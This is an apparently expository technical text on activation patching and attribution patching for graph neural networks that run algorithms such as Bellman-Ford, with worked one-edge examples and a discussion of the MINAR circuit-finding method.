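Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, used a weaker guarantee that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They made only edits that can't worsen the best solution, such as lowering a cost, so a solver that returns a higher-cost solution after the edit has become worse. This also works for shortest paths, because lowering an edge's weight can never lengthen the best route. Exact algorithms make this check unnecessary on small graphs, but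 it could help on graphs too large to solve repeatedly.

### Why a fixed prediction is the wrong goal

Other researchers try to prove that small edits can't change a network's prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) consider all the graphs an attacker could produce by adding or deleting up to a given number of edges. They call a network robust at a vertex if it predicts the same class there for all of those graphs. This goal makes sense when the edits shouldn't matter, for example when an attacker adds false links to change how a network classifies a web page.

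The network's prediction should equal the exact algorithm's answer on every edited graph, whether or not that answer has changed. Certifying that the prediction stays the same is the wrong goal for an algorithm whose answer depends on the edges, because a network that gave the same answer for every graph would meet it perfectly. In the breadth-first search example, adding sd must change d's predecessor from b to s, so a certificate that the prediction stays at b would prove that the network is wrong on the edited graph.

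With many simultaneous edits, even the fixed-prediction problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Single edits are far easier because an experimenter can run the network and the exact algorithm on every edited graph and compare the answers. A graph of 16 vertices has 120 pairs of vertices and one of 64 has 2,016, and each pair allows one edit, either adding the missing edge or removing the existing one. An experimenter cannot try every possible weight, but the thresholds divide each edge's weights into a few ranges, and testing several weights in each range covers every correct answer the edge can produce.

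## Copying internal states between the two graphs

When a network answers both graphs correctly, its two runs differ internally in many places, and only some of those differences produce the new answer. Patching identifies them by copying a value from one run into the other. On a graph network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on both graphs and store every vertex state and every message at each step.
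2. Choose a value to copy and the run that will receive it.
3. Run the network on the receiving graph again and overwrite the chosen value as soon as the network has computed it. The remaining steps use the receiving graph's own edge weights.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the two stored runs.

Copying a run's own value back into it should change nothing, which is a quick test of the code.

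The copied value can be a vertex's whole state, some of the state's entries (its channels) or a single message. Copying b's state changes what b keeps and what it sends to all its neighbours. Copying just the message from b to c changes only c's input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) draws the same distinction for neural networks in general and calls replacing a single connection "more surgical".

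Each copied value requires another run of the network. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this scales poorly in language models, where even the small version of GPT-2 has about 10,000 connections between its main components. Three steps on the example graph involve only 15 vertex states and 36 messages between neighbours, so an experimenter can test them all. But a fully connected network on 64 vertices sends about 4,000 messages per step, so it is better to start with the states, or to search backwards from the output as Conmy and colleagues do. For d's distance, the backward search finds which message into d matters, then which message into its sender matters, and so on back to the edited edge.

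### Recovery scores

The recovery score compares how far the patch moved the output with how far apart the two runs were:

$$R = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{receiving}}}{y_{\text{donor}} - y_{\text{receiving}}}$$

For a network that outputs distances, $y$ is the predicted distance at one vertex. For example, if c's predicted distance is 6 in the original run and 5.5 in the edited run, we can copy a state from the edited run into the original run. The score is 0 if c's distance stays at 6, 0.5 if it falls to 5.75, and 1 if it falls to 5.5.

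For a network that outputs predecessors, $y$ is the difference between the raw scores of the two competing candidates. At c, this is a's score minus b's. Raw scores work better than probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1 and depend on the other candidates.

The chosen predecessor changes when this difference crosses zero, which need not happen at a recovery of 0.5. Suppose the difference is the length of the route through b minus the length of the route through a. It is 8 − 6 = 2 in the original graph and 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 in the edited one. Copying into the original run then changes the predecessor only when recovery passes 0.8, while copying into the edited run changes it at 0.2. With the matched edit, which lowers sb to 1, the difference goes from 2 to −2, and the predecessor changes at 0.5 in both directions. Because the threshold varies, it is useful to report both the recovery score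 and whether the predecessor changed.

**Scores outside the range.** A patch that moves c's distance from 6 to 5.4 overshoots and scores 1.2, and one that moves it the wrong way, to 6.1, scores −0.2. Exact Bellman-Ford can't produce either result if the copied values come from the same step. Lowering an edge's weight never raises a distance at any step, so a mixture of the two runs always gives distances between theirs. A distance score outside the range therefore means the network departs from exact Bellman-Ford. The patch may, for example, have copied only one of two channels that have opposite effects. The mixture of copied and uncopied values may also be unlike anything that occurs in the network's normal use.

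The score is sensitive to prediction error when a vertex's distances in the two graphs are close. Vertex c's distances differ by only 0.5, so a prediction error of 0.05 shifts its score by 0.1. Vertex a's exact distance is the same in both graphs, so computing its score would mean dividing by zero or by noise. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, avoid the division by reporting only the change in the output. This is safer when the two runs are close, but it makes pairs with large edits hard to compare with pairs with small ones.

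Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score a recovery of $R$ as $1 - |1 - R|$, which penalises overshooting, so a recovery of 1.2 counts as 0.8. They copied values in both directions between prompts for a language model, and caution that averaging the two directions can hide a weak result in one of them. In Bellman-Ford, the two directions can give opposite results.

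### A network whose method is known

Patching is easiest to interpret on a network that provably runs a known algorithm. The shortest-path network of Nerem and colleagues is one. When its training loss is close to the minimum, it reduces to a single number per vertex and one simple rule per step:

$$\bar h_v^{(k)} = \mu^{(k)} \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(\bar h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu^{(k)} w_{uv}\big)$$

Here $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\nu^{(k)}$ are positive learned constants for step $k$. If they all equal 1, the rule is exactly Bellman-Ford. Other values also work if the scaling cancels by the last step. In the ideal two-step solution, the first step multiplies every distance by a constant and the second divides by it. Copying b's state between runs at the same step is safe because both runs use the same constant. A state copied from a different step could have the wrong scale.

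The proof works by counting non-zero parameters. A network of this design needs a minimum number of them to solve the training graphs. The minimum is 10 for two steps when each learned function has two layers. Bellman-Ford reaches that minimum, so a network with the lowest loss has no non-zero parameters left over for another method.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of parameters, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. On test graphs of up to 200 vertices, a two-step network had an average relative error of 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they ran the network three times in a row, for six steps in total, on random graphs of 1,000 vertices, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

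An error of 0.006 would amount to about 0.04 at c, which is small compared with the gap of 0.5 that a patch has to reproduce. An error of 0.288 would amount to about 1.7 and could hide the gap completely.

### Copying in both directions

The following table shows exact Bellman-Ford on the example graph with b's value copied in each direction. Each cell gives the distances of b, c and d in that order, and a dash means the search hasn't reached that vertex. All the numbers come from the algorithm.

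| Run | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sb = 5 | 5, –, – | 5, 6, 11 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Edited, sb = 2.5 | 2.5, –, – | 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 | 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 |
| Original, b set to 2.5 after step 1 | 2.5, –, – | 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 | 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 |
| Edited, b set to 5 after step 1 | 5, –, – | 2.5, 6, 11 | 2.5, 5.5, 7 | 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 |
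| Edited, b set to 5 after every step | 5, –, – | 5, 6, 11 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |

Copying the edited value into the original run has a permanent effect. Edge sb still gives b a candidate distance of 5, but b keeps its value of 2.5 because that is smaller. Vertex c settles at 5.5 and d at 6.5, so the recovery score is 1 at both.

Copying in the opposite direction has a temporary effect. In step 2, c receives the copied value and gets distance 6 through a, as in the original graph, but b reads the weight of sb again and returns to 2.5. Then c returns to 5.5 in step 3, and d to 6.5 in step 4.

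The score therefore depends on how long the network runs. At c, recovery is 1 after two steps and 0 after three or more. At d, it is still 1 after three steps and falls to 0 after four. An experimenter who tested only a four-step network in this direction might conclude that b's state doesn't matter, even though c gets its new distance through b.

The asymmetry arises because a vertex keeps its own value unless a neighbour provides a smaller one. A copied value that is too low therefore stays, while one that is too high lasts only until the graph's own edges provide a smaller one. The effect is always permanent in the direction that copies the smaller distance. For example, if the edit raises the weight of edge sa from 2 to 6, the original run has the smaller distance at a, so copying that distance into the edited run has a permanent effect.

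A network that didn't keep each vertex's own value would undo both patches. With the source held at 0, b would return to 5 in step 2 of the patched original run, and c would return to 6 in step 3.

The standard benchmark networks can also undo patches because they receive the edge inputs again at every step. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) describes how each step combines the inputs with the vertex states from the previous step.

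### Patching at every step

An experimenter can overwrite b's state after every step to stop it from recovering, as in the last row of the table. The edited run then gives c and d their original distances at every step.

The patching has to start early enough. If it starts after step 2, c has already received 5.5 and keeps it, so the final score is 0. Trying different starting steps shows when the difference spreads beyond b.

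In trained networks, copying may need to start even earlier than the algorithm suggests. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* applied the final decoder to a sorting network's states after each step. For half of 64 test sequences, the states after step 4 already decoded to the sorted answer, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. In such a network, a patch timed by the algorithm could come after the network has already reached its answer.

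Copying all the vertex states at a given step shows the most that a patch at that step could achieve. Doing this after step 1 is the same as running step 1 on one graph and the remaining steps on the other. In exact Bellman-Ford, copying every original state into the edited run after step 1 still gives a score of 0 at c from step 3 onward, so the low score for b alone is not evidence that the difference is somewhere else.

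Copying messages between the runs shows which route the difference takes from b. In the edited run, replacing the message from b to c with the one from the original run at every step keeps c at 6 and brings d to 7 by step 3, although b stays at 2.5. Replacing the message from b to d leaves the final distances unchanged. The effect on d must therefore pass through c.

### Patches that always work

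Some patches score 1 in any network, even one with random parameters, so they can't be used to learn how a particular network works. The clearest case is copying the edited edge's messages in both directions at every step. If the weight of sb affects the network only through those messages, copying them removes the only difference between the two runs, so the rest of the patched run must match the run on the other graph.

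This patch is still a useful check, because a score below 1 means either the code has an error or the weight reaches the output by another route. There is such a route when the decoder predicts b's predecessor, since the decoder uses the weight of sb directly.

Copying the states of both s and b after every step is nearly as uninformative. If the network passes messages only along edges, every other vertex then receives the same messages as in the other run, so its state must match too. Copying only the state of b is more useful because it shows whether the network also sends part of the difference through s. Exact Bellman-Ford never sends any of it through s, since the distance at s is always 0.

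It is more informative to copy the message from s to b without the message from b to s, or to copy it at only one step. In exact Bellman-Ford, copying the s-to-b message from the edited graph's run into the original run at any one step permanently lowers b's distance to 2.5.

Copying c's state after the last step is also bound to reproduce c's distance if the decoder uses only that state. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 pairs of prompts based on a grid graph and a ring graph. Copying the state at the last position recovered 0.60 of the difference at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. Later layers leave less computation between the patch and the answer, so high scores there are weaker evidence about where the model computed the answer.

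Predecessor outputs add a complication because the decoder uses the states of both vertices to score b as the predecessor of c. If b's state changes to 2.5 after the last step of the original run, c's distance stays at 6 because no more messages pass. The decoder could still choose b, since 2.5 + 3 is less than 6. The predicted distance and predecessor would then disagree, and the new predecessor would come from the decoder's comparison, not from message passing.

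### When a zero score is misleading

The distance at c is the smaller of two route lengths. If $w$ is the value at b, then

$$d_c = \min(6,\ w + 3)$$

As $w$ falls from 5 to 3, c stays at 6. Below 3, c falls by the same amount as $w$. A patch that moves b only part of the way from 5 to 2.5 can therefore have no effect at all:

| Share of b's difference copied | Value at b | Distance at c | Recovery at c |
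|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

This matters when a network spreads a distance over several channels. Suppose b's distance is the sum of five channels, each carrying a fifth of the difference. Copying up to four of them scores 0 and copying all five scores 1, so testing one channel at a time would find nothing. Because the score stays at 0 until all five are copied, it also causes problems for methods that estimate the effects of patches from gradients.

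A different pair of graphs avoids the problem. If sb is 2.5 in one graph and 1.5 in the other, c's shortest route runs through b in both, and c's distance changes from 5.5 to 4.5. Each of the five channels then scores 0.2. Since c's predecessor stays the same, this pair shows where the network stores the distance. The original pair shows how that distance affects the choice of predecessor.

**Backup routes.** A vertex can also have a second route that determines its distance when a patch blocks the best one. If the edit lowers sb to 0.5, d's distance falls from 7 to 4.5. The best route to d runs through c, but the direct route from b, with length 6.5, is now also shorter than the original 7. The table gives the exact recovery scores at d after Bellman-Ford finishes, when the patch copies messages into d at every step.

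| Copied messages | Edited into original | Original into edited |
|---|---|---|
| From c | 1 | 0.8 |
| From b | 0.2 | 0 |
| From both | 1 | 1 |

In the edited run, restoring only the original message from b seems to do nothing, because d doesn't use it. But once the patch also restores the message from c, the one from b accounts for the last 0.2. The separate scores add up to 0.8 in this direction and 1.2 in the other, while copying both messages together gives 1 each time. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) measures how two messages into the same component interact by subtracting the sum of their separate effects from their joint effect.

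Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also copy values in pairs and measure how much copying the later value adds to the effect of copying the earlier one. They interpret a large addition as a sign that the later value passes on the earlier one's effect. The example graph shows a problem with this interpretation. With sb at 2.5, copying b's edited state into the original run brings d to 6.5. Copying c's edited state as well adds nothing, even though all of b's effect on d passes through c.

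A better test is to copy b's state while resetting c to its original value of 6 after every step. The distance to d then stays at 7, which shows that b's state affects that distance through c.

Testing every pair of the 15 vertex states in the three-step example takes only 105 runs. On larger graphs, an experimenter can limit the tests to pairs of messages that enter the same vertex, where backup routes meet.

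### Predicted hints as a second path

In networks that feed their predicted hints back in, each step passes on b's distance twice, in b's state and in the decoded hint. If the patch replaces b's state before the decoder computes the hints, the hint for b changes too. If it replaces the state afterwards, the next step receives a state that corresponds to 2.5 and a hint of 5, and the result depends on which of the two the network relies on.

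Four runs on the same graph separate the two paths:

- Change neither the state nor the hints.
- Copy b's state but keep all later hints as they were in the receiving run.
- Copy b's hint but leave the state alone.
- Copy b's state before decoding and let the hints change with it.

If the state has an effect only when the hints can change too, the difference is passed on through the hints. Hints for pairs of vertices, such as scores for possible predecessors, need the same treatment because the decoder computes them from both vertices' states.

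The network must run on its own predictions during these tests. Training programs can feed in the correct hints instead, and in the original graph those hints would keep setting b's distance to 5 regardless of the patch.

Some networks, such as ForgetNet in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, pass only decoded hints from one step to the next, not the vertex states themselves. In these networks, a patch to b's state can affect later steps only through those hints.

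### Published experiments

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have copied states between two runs of a graph network on graphs that differ by one edge.

The closest work is by He and colleagues, who define activation patching for graph networks and apply related methods to the shortest-path network of Nerem and colleagues. But the two graphs in each of their pairs differ in every edge weight and every starting value. They also average each connection's score over all the vertices, so the scores don't show where in the input graph a difference arises.

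Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Enhancers for GNNs*, swapped a graph network's internal values between two graphs. They made the matching swap in a known causal model and searched for the internal values whose swap had the most similar effect. In their running example, a vertex's class is the most common class among its neighbours. However, the two graphs are separate samples, and the task is to classify vertices rather than run an algorithm step by step.

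Both *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) and *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (2024) swap values in a graph network and train it to give the output that known causal rules predict.

The predicted asymmetry between directions is therefore untested, but checking it would take little work because He and colleagues have already retrained the two-step network and released their code. An experimenter could lower the weight of edge sb from 5 to 2.5, copy b's original state into the edited run after step 1, and read c's distance after step 2. Applying the network a second time would give c's distance after step 4. If the network runs Bellman-Ford, the recovery score at c should be close to 1 after step 2 and close to 0 after step 4.

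## Finding the responsible neurons across many pairs

Copying b's whole state can show that b passes on the difference between two runs, but not which neurons are responsible. To find them, an experimenter would have to patch each connection between two neurons separately, and repeat this on many pairs of runs so the result doesn't depend on one graph. The network that He and colleagues trained on seven algorithms has 99,712 such connections. Testing each connection on the 128 graphs they used would take almost 13 million runs.

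### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without performing any of them. It uses gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as an internal value changes. If a neuron's activation is $z$ on the original graph and $z'$ on the edited graph, the estimated effect on the output $y$ of copying $z'$ into the original run is

$$\hat\Delta = (z' - z)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

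where the gradient comes from the original run. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all neurons. Each pair therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate between $z$ and $z'$. Taking a minimum breaks this condition. In the example graph, the distance to c is min(6, w + 3), where w is the weight of sb. Lowering w from 5 to 2.5 shortens that distance by 0.5. At w = 5, the shortest route runs through a, so a small change in w has no effect and the gradient is 0. At w = 2.5, the route runs through b and the gradient is 1. The estimates below come from the exact algorithm.

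| Gradient used | Average slope | Predicted drop in c's distance |
|---|---|---|
| At the original graph | 0 | 0 |
| At the edited graph | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average of those two | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Average along the whole line between them | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only the last estimate, which comes from integrated gradients, is right. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) developed this method to measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. The paper's example of a misleading gradient is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is 0. It equals min(x, 1), so its gradient is misleading for the same reason as the gradient of the distance to c.

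Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with attribution patching. Their version runs the network on $m$ blends of the two inputs and averages the gradients:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = (z' - z)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\bigg|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the edited one. For a weight edit, each blend is an ordinary graph in which sb has a weight between 2.5 and 5. The gradient is 1 while that weight is below 3, and this covers a fifth of the line from $x$ to $x'$, so the estimate is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

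The number and position of the blends affect the result. With 20 steps, the formula samples the weights 2.625, 2.75, 2.875, 3 and so on up to 5. Three are below 3, and one is exactly at the tie. The estimate is 0.375 if the program assigns the tie to a, and 0.5 if it assigns it to b. Sampling the middle of each step instead avoids the tie and gives 0.5.

A matched edit makes the estimate easier. If sb falls from 5 to 1, the threshold of 3 is halfway along the line, so averaging the gradients from the two ends already gives the correct drop of 2.

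Integrated gradients can still miss a backup route. When sb falls to 0.5, the shortest route to d runs through c at every point on the line. The message from b to d therefore gets a score of 0, although copying it alone into the original run shortens d's distance by 0.5. The method also guarantees that scores add up to the full change in the output only for inputs, not for neurons inside the network, whose activations may change unevenly along the line.

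### How good the estimates are

Most measurements come from language models, and the results are mixed. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and actual patching effects in a small model (R² = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, integrated gradients with ten steps reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.3%. On factual questions for another model, Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.7% to 63.9%.

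Zhang and Wang also developed a correction based on second derivatives, which often matches integrated gradients with less computation. But it relies on the network being smooth. A network built from minimums and ReLUs is made of linear pieces that meet at corners, and its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at those corners. At sb = 5, the corrected estimate for c would therefore still be 0.

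Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend using the estimates only to choose candidates, then actually patching the highest-ranked ones. Patching rules out neurons whose estimates were too high, but it can't recover a neuron whose estimate was wrongly close to 0, because that neuron never becomes a candidate. For edits that cross a threshold, candidates should therefore be chosen using integrated gradients, or at least gradients at both graphs.

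### How MINAR builds a circuit

In February 2026, He and colleagues released MINAR, which applies attribution patching to graph networks. To their knowledge, it is the first attempt to automate the search for circuits in such networks. MINAR treats every neuron as a separate component and looks for a small set of connections that reproduces the network's behaviour.

In a graph network, each neuron has a separate activation at every vertex, because all vertices share the same parameters. MINAR averages over them to give each connection a single score. For the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score is

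$$\text{score}(i,j) = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(G,G') \in P}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \psi_j}\,\right|$$

where $P$ is the set of graph pairs, $z_i^v$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at vertex $v$, $L_v$ is a loss that compares the predictions for $v$ on the two graphs, and $\psi_j$ is the receiving neuron. The absolute value comes last, after both averages. The integrated-gradients version averages over blends of the two graphs' inputs as well.

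MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection that isn't in the circuit yet, finds which input-to-output path through that connection has the largest total score, and adds that path. It repeats this until it has used the chosen number of connections.

Selecting connections individually can leave dead ends, which receive nothing from the input or don't lead to the output. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tests on matching verbs to their subjects, plain attribution patching selected a circuit of 100 connections in GPT-2, then one of 200. Both circuits were empty after the researchers removed the dead ends. MINAR prevents this by selecting paths instead of individual connections.

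### The Bellman-Ford circuit

He and colleagues first tested MINAR on the two-step shortest-path network of Nerem and colleagues, whose smallest possible solution has ten non-zero parameters. The network they retrained has 18,240 connections, and MINAR found a circuit of exactly ten connections within it.

The error was the sum of |1 − y/ŷ| over the vertices within two steps of the source, where y is the true distance and ŷ the predicted one, averaged over 300 test graphs of up to 200 vertices. The full network's error was 0.0578. Keeping only the ten connections lowered it slightly, to 0.0545, while removing only those ten raised it to about 21,870. Four more networks trained from different starting parameters contained circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

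Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without running the network on any graph, found the same ten, so the test is less demanding of the scoring method than it seems. Training had penalised non-zero parameters, so the connections the network needed were also the ones with large weights. The only method that failed was another simple baseline, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, which needed 12 connections. The result confirms that the network contains a ten-connection circuit, but it doesn't show that attribution patching is better at finding one than ranking connections by weight size.

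**Late pruning.** The full network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten connections didn't work by themselves until about 3,000. Circuits extracted during training show what happened between those two points.

| Training passes | Connections in the circuit | Circuit's test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
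| 20,000 (end of training) | 10 | 0.0545 |

The final circuit had appeared by pass 3,000. In some other networks, late training removes leftover circuits that had memorised examples. Here the working circuit depended on the additional connections until the penalty gradually made them unnecessary. A good test score therefore doesn't mean a network stores each distance in one place. In a network saved at pass 1,000, copying one channel at a time could easily miss a distance that is spread over several.

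**A network that learned to take a minimum.** He and colleagues had also trained a version without the zero-weight loops that let a vertex keep its own value. There, the layer finds only the best offer from the neighbours, x, and the network has to compare it with the vertex's own value, y. Its neurons learned to do this with the identity

$$\min(x, y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

In the example graph, s starts at 0 and every other vertex starts at 1,000. In step one, a has an offer of 2 from s. The ReLU gives 0, so a's value becomes 2. The best offer to s is 1,002, from a. The ReLU gives 1,002, and subtracting this from the offer keeps s at 0. In the trained network, the ReLU neuron switches on when 0.5905x is greater than 0.6102y, where x is the offer and y is the vertex's own value, so the offer has to be about 3% larger than that value.

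This circuit has 17 connections and a loss of 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. It took much longer to reach its final size. After 10,000 passes it still had 20 connections, and the extra ones also helped compute the minimum. It shrank to 17 only at around pass 18,000.

Patching a neuron like this one on its own can give a misleading score. Suppose sa rises from 2 to 3. In the exact version of the rule, both the offer to s and the ReLU's output rise from 1,002 to 1,003, so s stays at 0. Copying only the ReLU's new output into the original run would give s a distance of −1, and the neuron would get a large score for an edit that doesn't affect s.

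### One network for seven tasks

The second test used a network that is harder to interpret. He and colleagues trained it on seven tasks from the CLRS benchmark, with a separate encoder and decoder for each task and one shared processor. Each task had 10,000 training graphs of 4 to 16 vertices. The table gives the network's accuracy and the inputs they set to zero to create the second graph of each pair.

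| Task | Accuracy, 16 vertices | Accuracy, 80 vertices | Inputs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% | source, positions |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% | source, positions |
| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 81.5% | source, positions, weights |
| Prim | 81.2% | 48.2% | source, positions, weights |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% | source, positions, weights |
| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% | positions |
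| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% | positions |

The last two scores are higher on the larger graphs, but that may not mean the network handles large graphs better. Vertices in the larger graphs have about 4.3 neighbours on average, compared with 2.6 in the smaller ones, so a smaller share of their edges and vertices should be bridges and articulation points. A network that usually answers "no" would therefore score higher on the larger graphs.

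To judge a circuit, He and colleagues measured how many of the network's predictions it reproduces alone and how many change when it is removed. They combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. For most tasks, attribution patching found better circuits than ranking connections by weight, so here the patching scores added useful information. But the simple gradient with respect to each weight often did better than both versions of attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients.

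These measurements compare a circuit with the network rather than with the correct answer, so a faithful circuit must also reproduce the network's mistakes. On depth-first search, the network gets almost three in ten predictions wrong even on 16-vertex graphs. Searching for circuits only on pairs that the network handles correctly would separate the neurons that solve the task from those that cause errors.

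**Overlap between tasks.** The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford shared many connections, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. Each of these circuits contained less than 1% of the processor's connections. He and colleagues measured overlap as the total weight of the shared connections divided by the total weight of the connections in either circuit. They suggest this sharing could explain why training on related algorithms together improves performance.

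The choice of inputs to remove could account for part of the overlap. The same inputs, including the weights, were removed for all three tasks in the first group, so their circuits should all contain whatever neurons read weights. Similarly, the circuits for bridges and articulation points were both found by removing only the positions.

Even genuine overlap wouldn't prove that two tasks use the same method. Hanna and colleagues compared a GPT-2 circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit reproduced 61% of the model's performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reproduced only 20% on the category task. The equivalent test here would run the Dijkstra circuit on Prim's task and the Prim circuit on Dijkstra's.

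Another test uses one-edge edits that change the answer to only one task, such as lowering the weight of edge sb to 3.5. Neurons that respond to this edit only when the network runs Prim's algorithm are more likely to help choose the tree than to encode the new weight.

### Whole-input corruption and one-edge edits

For the Bellman-Ford network, He and colleagues set every weight to zero and started the source at 1,000 and all other vertices at 0. Exact Bellman-Ford would then give every vertex the distance 0 after one step. The difference between the two runs at a vertex is therefore its whole distance, and every neuron that helps compute distances can get a high score.

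A one-edge edit gives nonzero scores only to neurons whose activations differ between the two graphs, so it shows which neurons carry that change but misses those that do the same thing in both runs. In each of the two steps of the ten-connection circuit, for example, one connection reads a neighbour's distance, one reads the edge's weight, and three pass on the result. A weight edit doesn't change the starting distances, so the connection that reads them in step one always gets a score of 0. Weight edits can therefore find at most nine of the ten connections, and finding all nine requires some edits, such as one to ac, that first matter in step two.

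An experimenter can use the two methods in turn. Corrupting the whole input identifies the neurons that take part in the task. One-edge edits then show which of those neurons store b's distance, compare routes at c, or pass the result to d.

The changed inputs differ in how unusual they are. Lowering sb to 2.5 produces a graph that could have appeared in an ordinary data set, but a Bellman-Ford run never starts with the source at 1,000 and everything else at 0. Similarly, on the five tasks that start from a source, the seven-task network never trained on graphs without one. An internal value may then have a large effect because the network never trained on such inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists unfamiliar internal states among the main risks of patching and describes patching as most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled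 way.

Integrated gradients add more unusual inputs because they also use the blends. Halfway between He and colleagues' two inputs, every vertex, including the source, starts at 500. With 20 steps, the source starts at least as high as the other vertices in the first ten blends, counting from the corrupted end. In those blends, exact Bellman-Ford on the example graph would leave a, b, c and d at their starting values, so half of the gradients would come from inputs where no route from the source matters.

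Edits that add or remove an edge have a similar problem, because the blends would contain an edge whose flag is 0.5, which no real graph has. Actual patches are safer for these edits, at least for checking the highest scores.

He et al. left the vertices and edges unchanged so that each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. They compare this with research on language models that changes words but keeps the sentence structure. That research often changes only one word, however. Hanna et al., for example, pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". Changing one edge of a graph is closer to this than replacing all of its features.

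He and colleagues also remark that one could change the structure itself, particularly for bridges and articulation points, which depend only on structure. As the table shows, setting the positions to zero doesn't change which edges are bridges, so the correct answer is the same for both graphs. The scores then reflect how the network's predictions change when it can no longer tell vertices apart by position. Removing bd from the example graph makes cd a bridge, so a neuron that helps the network recognise bridges should respond. Keeping a masked slot for bd preserves the match between activations that He and colleagues wanted.

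*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models, notes that the second input in a pair largely defines the task under study. A circuit found by removing positions may differ from one found by removing edges, even if both are correct.

### Averaging over vertices

MINAR averages over all vertices, which suits a corruption that affects the whole graph. A one-edge edit may leave most vertices unaffected. If an edit changes one distance in a 64-vertex graph, averaging divides the effect by 64, and small errors at the other 63 vertices can hide it.

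The exact record shows which vertices to include in the average. When the weight of edge sb falls to 2.5, the distances to b, c and d fall by 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average drop is 0.7 over all five vertices and about 1.17 over the three affected ones. A separate average over the unaffected vertices serves as a control.

Most of that 1.17 comes from b, whose distance changes directly with the edited weight. Dividing each vertex's effect by its own correct change, as a recovery score does, gives b, c and d equal influence, but the average should then leave out vertices with very small changes. If the question is how the network chooses a route, the average should include only vertices whose predecessor changes, which here means only c.

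A neuron's activation at vertex b can change the prediction at a different vertex, c. MINAR averages over all the places where a neuron is active. If each vertex and step has a separate score, the experimenter can instead combine scores only from vertices that have the same role across graphs, such as the end of the edited edge, the vertex whose predecessor changes, and the vertices in between.

For tasks with predecessor outputs, subtracting the old predecessor's score from the new one's gives a number that should rise at every changed vertex. The pair of scores differs between vertices. When sb replaces ac in the spanning tree, b's predecessor changes from c to s and c's changes from a to b, so subtracting a's score from b's at both vertices would be meaningless.

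### Averaging over pairs

Effects can cancel when a data set contains both raising and lowering edits. Suppose a connection in a two-step network passes b's distance on to c, and the data set contains one edit that lowers sb from 5 to 2.5 and another that raises it from 2.5 to 5. The table gives the exact effects of copying b's new distance into the run on the first graph of each pair.

| Edit | Change at c | Absolute change | Share of the correct change |
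|---|---|---|---|
| sb from 5 to 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| sb from 2.5 to 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

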